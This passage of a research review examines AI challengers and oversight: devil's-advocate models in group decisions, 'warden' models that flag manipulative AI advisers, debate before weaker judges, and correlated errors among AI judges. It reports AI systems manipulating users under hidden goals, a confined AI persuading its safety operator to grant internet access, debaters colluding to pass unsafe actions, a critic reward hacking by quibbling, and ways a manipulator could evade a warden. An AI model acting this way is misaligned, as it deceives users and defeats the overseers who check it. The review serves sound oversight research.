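Groups that argued with the more active critic of RiskComp performed best but rated their own performance and teamwork lowest. An organisation that chose a challenger by asking people how well it had worked could therefore discard the most useful one.

Later studies examined groups in which one member has less power than the rest. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior member said that a model's objections made disagreeing feel less lonely. Another preferred not to use AI if the outcome would be the same, because "it's better to use less energy". The study suggests, as a hypothesis, that moderate challenge improves decisions while too much overloads the group.

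*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) tested a way for a group's low-ranking member to object sincerely but anonymously. The member could privately send an argument to a model, which rephrased it and presented it as its own. This often left participants feeling less safe and less satisfied, possibly because anonymity offers little protection in a small group with only one likely dissenter. When the model instead produced its own counterarguments, the discussion broadened and the atmosphere improved.

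A November 2026 experiment that two of the RiskComp researchers helped run provides stronger evidence of better decisions. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), 138 groups of three strangers had to choose among three candidates for a university post. For each candidate, every member saw four ratings that the whole group had and two that only they had. Each member's information favored a different candidate, so the group had to combine what they knew to identify the best one.

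In 92 of the groups, GPT-5 followed the chat. After each new message, it scored how helpful it would be to summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or play devil's advocate. The devil's advocate score rose when people agreed quickly without considering alternatives. GPT-5 intervened only if a score exceeded 70 out of 100.

All three members chose the best candidate in 15 of the 46 unaided groups (33%) and in 52 of the 92 groups with GPT-5 (57%). The success rate was the same whether GPT-5 wrote to the whole group or to each member privately. GPT-5 had no access to the candidates' ratings, so it had no evidence of its own, but it may have prompted members to share theirs. When it wrote to the whole group, members revealed an average of 2.3 private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in unaided groups.

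The devil's advocate may have contributed little to the improvement. Nearly every participant also received a summary, and the experiment didn't test the three kinds of message separately. Groups with GPT-5 were much more likely to vote unanimously, and a group counted as correct only if all three members picked the best candidate. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from one holdout joining two people who were already right.

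### A model that watches for manipulation

One can prompt a model to give warnings only when it finds signs of a problem, instead of telling it to oppose a group. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) does this with a "warden", a second model that reads a person's conversation with an AI system and sends the person private advice. The warden can't see the other model's private reasoning, block its messages or communicate with it. The user can ignore the advice, and so acts as both incumbent and adjudicator.

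The researchers tested the warden in a study of 120 people, some of whom had a warden and some of whom did not. Each person had four conversations of about ten turns. In two of them, chosen at random, the AI system had a hidden goal and tried to steer the person towards a bad decision. In the other two, it gave honest help. Gemini 3 Flash played the manipulator, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash was the warden.

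The manipulator got the decision it wanted 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one. Both figures include people who would have made the same choice without manipulation, so the manipulator changed fewer than 65.4% of decisions even without a warden. The warden also reduced the share of users who made the right decision with an honest, helpful system by 8.6 percentage points.

| Scenario | What the manipulator wanted | Drop in its success with a warden | Warden's effect when the system was helpful |
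|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | A worse fund with a high broker's fee | 45 points | Encouraged some users to avoid the worst case instead of seeking the best expected return |
| File access | Access to the user's whole home directory | 39 points | Users typically offered narrower access |
| Board pitch | A bold plan that would probably pay less | 38 points | More users chose the better plan |
| Hiring | The weaker candidate | 19 points | Mistook discussion of trade-offs for steering |

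The hiring result was not statistically significant, but the sample was too small to be good evidence that the warden failed. The 240 manipulative conversations were spread over four scenarios, so only about 30 people with a warden and 30 without one faced a manipulator in each, and a drop of 19 points could be chance. A smaller effect in hiring would still make sense. In the investment scenario, users can check a warning by calculating each fund's expected return. Hiring has no comparable calculation, so it is harder for the warden to tell an honest doubt from a manipulative one and for the user to know whether the warden is right.

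Some manipulators also received the user's personality scores and answers about programming and investing. This information didn't significantly increase their success in any scenario, although the sample may have been too small to detect a modest effect.

### Wardens weaker than the manipulator

Wachowiak and colleagues then replaced the human users with language models and ran 16,212 simulated conversations in 14 scenarios. In one scenario, an AI system confined to a closed test environment tried to persuade its safety operator to give it unrestricted internet access. The main set of 9,408 conversations used seven families of models, such as Claude and GPT, with each family's strongest model trying to manipulate its weakest. The manipulator succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden and 12.3% with one. The warden also reduced helpful systems' success rate by 14.8 percentage points, considerably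 more than with human users.

The warden's capability made little difference. The manipulator succeeded 10.8% of the time when the warden was as capable as the manipulator, 12.8% when it was moderately capable, and 13.5% when it was no more capable than the target. So a model that can be manipulated in its own conversations can still recognise much of the manipulation in someone else's.

Part of the reason may be that the warden only has to watch for the signs of manipulation listed in its instructions, such as false urgency and growing pressure after a refusal, while the target also has to carry on the conversation and reach a decision. In another set of simulations, the researchers removed the warden and told the target to look for such signs itself. This protected the target about as well as some wardens did, though several wardens did better. Anyone considering a warden should compare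 it with a simple instruction to be careful, which takes almost no effort to add.

These simulations are a poor guide to how much a warden would help people. The target models followed the warden's advice against manipulators extremely closely, more closely than the human participants did. The manipulator's general instructions also didn't mention a warden. A manipulator that knew about one could avoid obvious pressure and mislead the user by choosing which facts to mention. A weak warden might cope with this kind of gaming much less well than a strong one.

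### False alarms

The warden had instructions to stay silent if a request seemed routine, if the user was handling the situation well or if its concerns were speculative. It still warned people about honest systems. In one investment conversation, it criticised a helpful broker for repeatedly emphasising a fund called Anchor and asking a leading question. But Anchor had the best expected return, and in another conversation the warden had urged a user to resist a manipulative broker and stick with Anchor.

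In a hiring conversation, the warden flagged the adviser for raising new doubts about a candidate just after the user expressed a preference for that person, though an honest adviser might well do the same. In the board scenario, it warned that a helpful colleague was "subtly but persistently" steering the user away from the bold plan by pointing out obstacles, although the bold plan was the worse choice.

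These warnings are about how the adviser behaved, not whether the advice was good. Honest advisers also repeat themselves and raise doubts at awkward moments, so such behaviour is weak evidence of manipulation. A false alarm about file access was better justified. The AI system had asked to read an entire website folder to find an illustration or a text file. The warden suggested sharing just those files, and a user who did so lost very little.

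The harm from false alarms depends on how common manipulation is. In the experiment, half of the conversations were manipulative. If only 50 in 1,000 were, and the warden's effects stayed the same, it would prevent about 18 bad decisions and spoil about 82 good ones. That would be worthwhile only if a manipulated decision did nearly five times as much harm as a spoiled one. Giving a hostile program access to all one's files may well be that much worse than refusing an honest one, but choosing a slightly worse fund probably isn't. If the two errors are equally harmful, the warden does more good than harm only when more than about 20% of conversations are manipulative. That threshold is rough, because the 8.6-point estimate comes from only 240 conversations and counts a user who offered narrower file access as having made a bad decision.

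The warden labelled each warning as medium or high risk, and sending only the high-risk ones should spare users many false alarms. In the simulations, it issued more than twice as many high-risk warnings when it watched a manipulator as when it watched an honest system, but medium-risk warnings were 15 points less common with manipulators. A medium-risk warning alone was therefore a reason to trust the other system slightly more. However, some of the medium-risk warnings may also have protected people from real manipulators.

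### What makes an objection worth hearing

Users can do more with a warning if it contains evidence they lacked. Someone who learns that access to the home directory exposes all their personal files, and that a website project doesn't need it, can refuse without trusting the warden. In some simulations, Wachowiak and colleagues replaced the full warnings with a fixed notice that the conversation was risky. Manipulators succeeded 23 points less often with the full warnings than with the notice. Human users may react differently, but the result fits the experience of radiologists arbitrating an AI system's flags, who saw where it had found something suspicious but got no argument for why it mattered.

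Reasons can also get lost before they reach the person who decides. In *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, Hill (2026) describes a process in which an analyst writes a careful assessment, an AI system summarises it accurately, a manager turns it into a briefing and an executive approves the result. Uncertainty and dissent can disappear along the way even when each step is done competently. Hill argues from theory and doesn't measure how often this happens. A warden avoids the problem by writing directly to the user, but that is much harder to arrange in an army or a large bank, where senior people can't read every objection in full.

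Sincerity is harder to define for a model. The nearest equivalent is objecting more often to bad decisions than to good ones. A model that must oppose everything, like the essay-grading Skeptic, can't do this, so people can learn only from its arguments, as when two models argue before a judge. But Nemeth's second experiment suggests that people also react to the role. Her participants knew when the devil's advocate believed her own arguments, and they still came up with no more ideas than when she didn't. None of the experiments with language models separates the effect of the role from the effect of the objections themselves. A researcher could do this by giving all participants the same warnings and telling half of them that the model had been instructed to object in every conversation.

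A challenger that can stay silent can save its objections for the cases that deserve them, which also spares users effort. But a user whose warden gives no warning may assume the conversation is safe and become less careful than someone without a warden. The 30.4% of manipulation attempts that still succeeded may include some that the warden missed and others where the user ignored its advice. Better detection would help with the missed attempts, while users who ignore warnings need clearer evidence or more reason to listen.

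## Debate between models before a weaker judge

If two models know far more about a question than the person choosing between them, that person may be unable to assess either the answer or the objection to it, even when the evidence is presented clearly. AI safety researchers have studied debate as a way to address this problem since 2018. In a debate, two models argue before a less capable judge, either a person or a weaker model, who decides which one won.

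### The original game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two models each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A person decides which model gave the most true and useful information, and that model wins. The two may give the same answer, though most later experiments assign them opposite ones.

In one of the paper's examples, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If both debaters always choose their strongest reply, they follow the one line of argument that decides the question, and the judge has to settle only its last step instead of comparing everything about the two places.

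Some disputes shrink quickly this way. Suppose Alice gives a false count of the prime numbers below one million. She must also give counts for the lower and upper halves of the range, and at least one of these must be wrong too. Bob picks that half, Alice splits it again, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can check. With perfect play, a judge limited to quick checks can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took.

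The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". That favours the truth only if the honest debater can find the flaw in a lie and the judge can recognise it, even if the judge already believed the lie. Debaters must also be unable to fake evidence, because argument alone cannot establish some facts, such as how an unseen coin landed. Finally, training must produce debaters who play close to their best, or a more skilful liar will beat an honest opponent.

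Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits, with a small image classifier as the judge. Given six random pixels from an image, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the six pixels, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. In these games, the liar had to name its false digit in advance. When it didn't have to, and could win through any mistake the judge made, the honest debater won 74.4% of the time.

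### Why hidden texts made debate look better

The first convincing results with language models came from reading comprehension. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) had two models read a science-fiction story that the judge couldn't see and argue for different answers to a question about it. A program marked their quotations as genuine or not. For comparison, some judges questioned a single adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time.

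| Judge | Unaided | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Model judges were more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was more persuasive. This fits the idea that an opponent can make a model's skill at arguing useful to the judge.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, then tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions in which judge and debaters saw the same material. Debate again beat a single adviser, but it clearly beat letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. Without a hidden text, GPT-3.5 gained a little from debate as a judge, and Gemini Pro 1.0 did not clearly gain. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse with debate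 than without it, and so did Gemini Pro 1.5, the same model as the debaters.

The hidden text matters because debaters can quote it. A genuine quotation gives the judge a fact that may settle the question and takes no special skill to use. Kenton and colleagues point out that in the earlier study, quotations alone helped judges more than quotations with arguments. In their own tests, judges did best when they could read the article themselves. When the debaters' only advantage is better reasoning, they have no such fact to quote, so the judge has to follow their reasoning. A judge who could do that reliably would often have got the answer alone.

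The researchers read 12 logic-task debates that their strongest judge had decided wrongly. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error of its own, and the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's case.

### What the judge must be able to do

Later models have had more success without hidden texts. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed, and neither could then change sides. In three of five pairings of debaters with a weaker judge, adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. It made no difference in the other two.

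In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was hardly better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, especially since the same two lacked both conditions, but an organisation can test for both before it installs a challenger. Rebuttals added no measurable benefit, so a single critique may be enough, and it takes less compute than a full debate.

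People may learn more from a debate than some models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people questions about obscure scientific and technological developments, such as whether there are safety concerns about mirror life. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the general topic. After they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among people who heard a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

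The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but the debate group started about ten points lower than the single-adviser group and finished only nine points higher. The study's five human experiments produced 507 judgments, or about 100 per experiment, and a nine-point gap between groups of that size could be due to chance. The study therefore provides stronger evidence that people learned something from debate than that debate beats a single adviser.

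When the judges were models, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop just short of statistical significance. Both judges answered most questions correctly without debate, so misleading arguments could lower their accuracy more than sound arguments could raise it.

### Arguments in which nobody can find the flaw

Even an able judge can't help if the honest debater can't find the error in the other side's argument. Suppose Alice supports a false conclusion with 100 steps that all look plausible, but one is wrong. Under the usual rules, Bob, the honest debater, has to name the wrong step. If he can only guess, he will be right one time in a hundred. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it has arisen in experiments as well as in theory.

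*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives Bob an easier job. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, assigns each a probability. Alice then picks one of his estimates and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this with the smaller claim she picked until they reach a claim a person can judge. Bob wins if neither of them can find the flaw.

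In the example, Bob could give each step a 99% chance of being true. If the steps are independent, the chance that all 100 are true is about 37%, so he has cast doubt on the conclusion without finding the error. To defend the conclusion, Alice would have to show that a particular estimate is wrong. The paper proves, under certain assumptions, that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice without using much more computing power than she does.

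This protection can also block honest arguments. A true conclusion that depends on 100 sound steps gets the same 37%, and Alice may be unable to prove that any one step deserves 100% instead of 99%. She is sure to win only with a "stable" argument, one whose conclusion holds when the probabilities change slightly. For a computer program, this might mean enough overlapping tests that no single one is essential. If she can't find a stable argument, the method rejects a true claim. This trade-off is sensible where a false approval does much more harm than a wrong refusal.

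A July 2026 version corrects an error that the original definition of stability caused in the main theorem. The proof assumes that both players have found strategies close to their best, but a trained model may not have done so.

### Letting the models concede

In prover-estimator debate, a person still has to settle the last step. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to have the models settle as much as possible themselves. Two models, called consultants, first answer a question separately. If their answers differ, each reads the other's argument and looks for the crux, the premise or step that causes their disagreement. For instance, two models that recommend different doses of a drug might find that only one had assumed healthy kidneys. Each then either keeps its answer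 or adopts the other's. They continue until they agree or reach five turns, and a weaker model reads the transcript and decides.

The researchers took expert-level multiple-choice questions from three benchmarks and kept 620 cases in which the consultants disagreed and exactly one was right. They used two pairs of consultants and two judges, GPT-4o-mini and the very small Gemma-3-4B. The table gives average accuracy.

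| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 | Both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Standard debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Two separate arguments, no discussion | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Always taking the stronger consultant's answer | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate by 12.9 points, but debate did very badly. Choosing between the two answers at random would have scored 50%. Judges did better when they read two separate arguments than a debate, so the exchange between the debaters seems to have confused them more than it helped.

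The last row is a harder test. An organisation that knew which consultant was usually right could have ignored the discussion and scored slightly higher on average. Discussion scored higher than the stronger model with GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2, but with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 it scored lower than both the stronger model and two separate arguments.

### Agreement on the truth and on an error

Only 12 of the 619 completed discussions between the consultants ended without agreement. The accuracy of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts implies that the consultants agreed on the right answer in about 62% of cases and on a wrong one in about 36%. Jiang and colleagues call agreement on a wrong answer an "agreement trap". The discussion creates this false agreement between consultants whose answers initially differed, and so removes the adjudicator's sign that something was wrong.

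GPT-4o-mini accepted 605 of the 607 agreements, so it hardly acted as a check. The consultants' confidence ratings (low, medium or high) wouldn't have helped it much either. Judging by the calibration scores, the consultants were nearly as confident when they settled on a wrong answer as when they settled on the right one.

Whether permission to concede helps depends on whether the consultants' agreements are right more often than the judge would be. Let *t* be the share of discussions that end in agreement on the truth, *d* the share that end without agreement, and *q* the judge's chance of picking the right side of an open dispute. If the judge accepts every agreement, accuracy is *t* + *dq*. In standard debate every dispute stays open, so accuracy is *q*. If *q* is the same in both, conceding is better when *t*/(1 − *d*), the share of agreements that are right, is greater than *q*. Here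 about 63% of the agreements were right, so a judge who could settle 70% of the disputes correctly would do better with debate.

The pattern was much the same with GPT-4 added as a stronger judge for the first pair of consultants. Disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges but trailed it by about 3 points with the stronger ones.

The study can't show how the method would work across all questions, because it leaves out those on which both consultants start with the same wrong answer and so have no disagreement to resolve. It also assumes that the consultants honestly try to find the truth.

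### The case for fixed opposition

Fixed opposition requires each debater to defend its side to the end. Its main advantage is that it prevents debaters from giving in too soon. Without it, GPT-4o switched to the other consultant's answer in 86% of its moves, and in 36% it abandoned a right answer for a wrong one. On the hardest benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4 started with the right answer in 63.6% of its disagreements with GPT-4o, but after the two models talked, the judges were right only about 38% of the time.

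Carro and colleagues saw a similar weakness when judges deliberated in panels. When the judges on a panel were alike, those in the minority were more likely to give up an initially right answer than to correct an initially wrong one. In more diverse panels, the reverse was true.

Collusion is the other danger. If two models share the goal of getting an unsafe action approved, permission to concede lets them agree immediately, and a judge like GPT-4o-mini will almost certainly accept. Jiang and colleagues write that debate is similarly vulnerable to dishonest models. That may be true if a model opposes only because it is instructed to, since it can argue badly on purpose. The claim is less convincing if training rewards each debater only for beating the other, because a debater that lets a lie pass then loses.

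### The case for permission to concede

The drawback of forced opposition is that one debater must build the best possible case for an answer it might otherwise reject, and a weak judge then has to find the flaws in that case. The judge also has to settle disputes that the models could have resolved themselves once one of them found a mistake. The original game avoided part of this problem. Irving and colleagues stressed that neither model had to lie, because both could choose the same answer at the start. But a debater that dropped its answer partway through lost.

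Telling a critic that it may concede isn't enough if its rewards favour opposition. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model to play both Alice, who solved mathematics problems, and Bob, who criticised her solutions, before a fixed, weaker judge. Some versions of Bob were told to confirm correct solutions, but Bob gained only when the judge ruled against Alice. He often conceded early in training but later rarely did, whatever his instructions, and he began to quibble about the wording of problems.

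Training with debate still helped Alice, whose accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when she trained without a critic. Her accuracy also held up better as training continued. Kenton and colleagues tried allowing draws in preliminary experiments, but this did no better than training without a critic. With a deliberately weakened judge, letting Alice reply to Bob improved the results, so rebuttals may help more in training than Elasky and colleagues found they did in use.

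The critic's role in that earlier study suggests a compromise. The critic could agree with the proposed answer, so it wasn't forced to defend a falsehood, but it had to choose its position before seeing any arguments and couldn't change it afterward. This prevents the critic from giving in during the discussion, but it doesn't prevent an error that both models make from the start. The judge must still settle any remaining disagreements, and Elasky and colleagues found no benefit where the judge failed to check the critic's claims.

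An organisation could instead let the models talk but show the adjudicator their first answers, so that it knows which agreements began as disputes. GPT-4o-mini had that information in the transcripts but still accepted nearly every agreement. The first answers would be more useful to an adjudicator that could reopen the question.

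## Shared errors when language models check each other

When two models make the same mistake from the start, they don't debate it, so the adjudicator never learns of it. Engineers faced the same problem with ordinary software. By the 1980s, some had separate teams write several versions of a critical program and ran the versions side by side. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a set amount. This protects passengers only if the two programs fail in different situations.

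### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Working separately, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification, for an anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

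Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. Given their individual failure rates, independent failures would have produced only about 126 such cases. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

The shared faults involved students from both universities, so a common background doesn't explain them. In one case, students had to test whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student handled only one of these possibilities. About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone. They also suggest that compilers and tests catch most careless slips, so the faults that remain tend to be common misunderstandings.

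*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs that AI coding agents had written from the same specification. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with an expected 115. The agents' most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many used the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller one can sometimes contain them.

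Using a different agent made little difference. Among pairs of programs that each failed at least once, 65% of same-agent pairs and 55% of different-agent pairs failed on exactly the same cases.

A majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, though the worst groups of three still failed 419 times. One program accounted for more than half of all the failures, and the other 47 averaged about 173. Voting was therefore very good at overruling the one bad program but much less useful against the shared mistake.

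### The arithmetic of false agreement

Suppose two checkers judge a set of false claims. The first wrongly accepts a share *p*₁ of them and the second a share *p*₂. If their errors are independent, they both accept a share *p*₁*p*₂.

The correlation between their errors, ρ, measures how far they depart from independence. It is the covariance of the errors divided by the product of their standard deviations. The covariance is the amount by which false agreement exceeds *p*₁*p*₂, and an error with probability *p* has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)). Rearranging gives:

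false agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ · √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) · √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

False agreement requires both checkers to make the same error, so its rate can't exceed the better checker's error rate. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana's *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* defines coverage as 1 minus the ratio of false agreement to the better checker's error rate. This is the share of the better checker's errors that the other exposes by disagreeing.

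With error rates of 10% and 5%, the results are:

| Error correlation | False agreement | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 77% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 3.8% | 25% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 5% | 0% |

The correlation can't reach 1 here because one checker makes twice as many errors as the other. The weaker checker would expose none of the better one's errors, though someone who saw a correlation of 0.69 might think it was still of some use.

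If the incumbent is weaker than the challenger, the denominator should be the incumbent's error rate. A challenger with a 5% error rate that shares all its errors with a 10% incumbent still exposes half of the incumbent's errors, only because it is more accurate.

When both checkers have the same error rate *p*, coverage simplifies to (1 − *p*)(1 − ρ). If errors are rare, coverage is almost exactly 1 − ρ. For example, if two models each miss 1% of bad proposals and their errors have a correlation of 0.4, coverage is 59%. Cutting both error rates tenfold would greatly reduce the number of shared errors, but if the correlation stayed at 0.4, the challenger would still catch only about 60% of the remaining errors.

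### Measuring how alike two models are

The rate at which two models agree is a poor measure of how much their errors overlap, because accurate models agree mostly by being right. If two models are each right on 90% of questions and their errors are independent, both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%, so their results match on 82%.

An older measure, error consistency, corrects for the agreement expected by chance. If two models' results would match on 82% of questions by chance but actually match on 91%, their error consistency is 0.5, because 91% is halfway between 82% and 100%. For two equally accurate models, error consistency equals the correlation between their errors on those questions.

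*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) adapts this measure for multiple-choice questions. The adapted version, CAPA, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it distinguishes a model that slightly prefers an answer from one that is nearly certain of it.

The researchers used CAPA to examine whether AI judges favour models like themselves. Nine judges marked 39 models' written answers to 8,707 difficult exam questions without an answer key. The models had also answered multiple-choice versions of the questions, which provided a measure of their accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice questions, however, the smaller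 Qwen model had scored 41% and Llama 51%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models more like themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' accuracy.

A judge without an answer key has to rely on its own judgement, so even without favouritism it will tend to pass a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* by using one model's answers as the key for marking others. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers as wrong whenever its own answer was wrong.

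Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of the trend. Better models can still share fewer errors in total. Suppose two models that each miss 30% of false claims, with a correlation of 0.2 between their errors, are replaced by two that each miss 10%, with a correlation of 0.5. The newer pair is safer overall because false agreement falls from 13% to 5.5%, but coverage, the share of the incumbent's errors that the challenger catches, also falls, from 56% to 45%.

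### Pairing models from different families

Buying the challenger from another company may not prevent shared errors, because different models often give the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. Among 71 models on one set of exam questions, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Among 349 models on another set, it was 42%, compared with 13%.

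These rates were only about 2 percentage points higher on the first set and 7 points higher on the second when the two models had the same developer. Accuracy had a larger effect on the first set, where the rate rose by over 5 points for each standard deviation increase in either model's accuracy.

These figures concern questions with several possible answers. Gorbett and colleagues provide more direct evidence on yes-or-no verdicts. They had 15 openly available models from five families judge the same true and false claims in five datasets. They recorded the models' answers and trained probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true.

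Pairing models from different families instead of the same family cut the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one kind of probe, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

Part of the explanation is accidental. Two families contained only one model each, so those models could appear only in mixed pairs, and they were less accurate than average. But the result was similar without them. For the first kind of probe, the part of false agreement due to correlation fell from 4.9% to 3.8%, while the part that independent errors would produce rose from 4.9% to 5.1%. About half of false agreement came from ordinary inaccuracy, which a change of family does not reduce.

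Individual results ranged from 0.5% to 29%, depending on the pair and the dataset, so an average gain of about one point is a weak reason to choose a challenger by its model family.

Accuracy had a larger effect. When the researchers adjusted the models' answers and the probes to give "true" equally often, false agreement was 13.3% for the answers and 9.1% for the first kind of probe, and nearly all of the difference came from the probes' lower error rates. Even so, disagreement between two probes exposed only about 40% of the better probe's errors.

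### Contradictions that two models share

Measuring false agreement normally requires knowing which claims are false, but Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some of it without that knowledge. They give each model two complementary claims, exactly one of which is true, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is false.

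Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs of claims, and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. If both also accept the true claim in 6 of those 10, the check proves that false agreement is at least 6%. In the other 4, both models reject the true claim, which the researchers call a shared flip. A shared flip involves no contradiction, so to anyone who doesn't know the answer it looks like two correct verdicts.

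How much the check detects therefore depends on how inconsistent the models are. On the models' ordinary answers, it detected 71% to 98% of false agreement, depending on the dataset, but largely because the models tended to answer yes. After the researchers corrected for this tendency, it detected 30% to 78%. For probes trained on both claims of each pair, the detection rate was as low as 5% on one dataset.

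A good result on this check is therefore poor evidence of safety. Two models trained never to contradict themselves could still share many false beliefs. The check also requires exactly one claim in each pair to be true, which is easy to guarantee for numbers but harder for a question such as whether a payment is suspicious. To find shared flips, someone has to check cases on which the models agree.

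### Nine judges and about two votes

If one challenger misses too much, an organisation might add more challengers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much independent information a panel of nine models from seven families provides. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli treated the answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators as correct.

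Kohli borrowed a formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish. Neighbours often give similar answers, so interviewing ten people on one street reveals less than interviewing ten people from different towns. If *n* votes each have variance *v* and an average correlation of ρ, their average has variance *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. An average of *m* independent votes has variance *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives:

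*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

The nine judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. Adding more judges at that correlation can't raise the number of equivalent votes above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, barely more often than the best single judge, at 71.8%. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual weaknesses would have reached about 94%. Some questions were ambiguous, so some apparent shared errors may be reasonable readings that most annotators didn't choose. But ambiguity can't be the main explanation, because on questions where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the judges were still worth only 2.67 independent votes.

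Using judges from different model families again reduced the correlation between their errors only slightly, from an average of about 0.44 within families to 0.39 between them. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

*SynthAVE* (2026) applied the same formula to 21 judge configurations that checked product labels for online shops and found that they were worth about 2.6 votes. The correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them, so adding a new family helped much more than adding a new prompt. The panel also outperformed each of its members. Diversity can help on some tasks, but in both studies the panel was worth far fewer votes than it had members.

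Disagreement within Kohli's panel was still informative. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 91% of the time, and when they didn't, the majority was right 63% of the time. A person who reviewed every split vote would have seen about 90% of the panel's errors but would have had to review 68% of the questions.

The average correlation between pairs of models is also not enough to estimate how often every model on a panel will be wrong at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%, more than twice the rate expected from their pairwise correlations. Some of those 17 may have wrong answers in the key, since a wrong key looks the same in the results as a mistake that every model makes. But if the problems are too hard for all the models, adding another similar model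 is unlikely to help.

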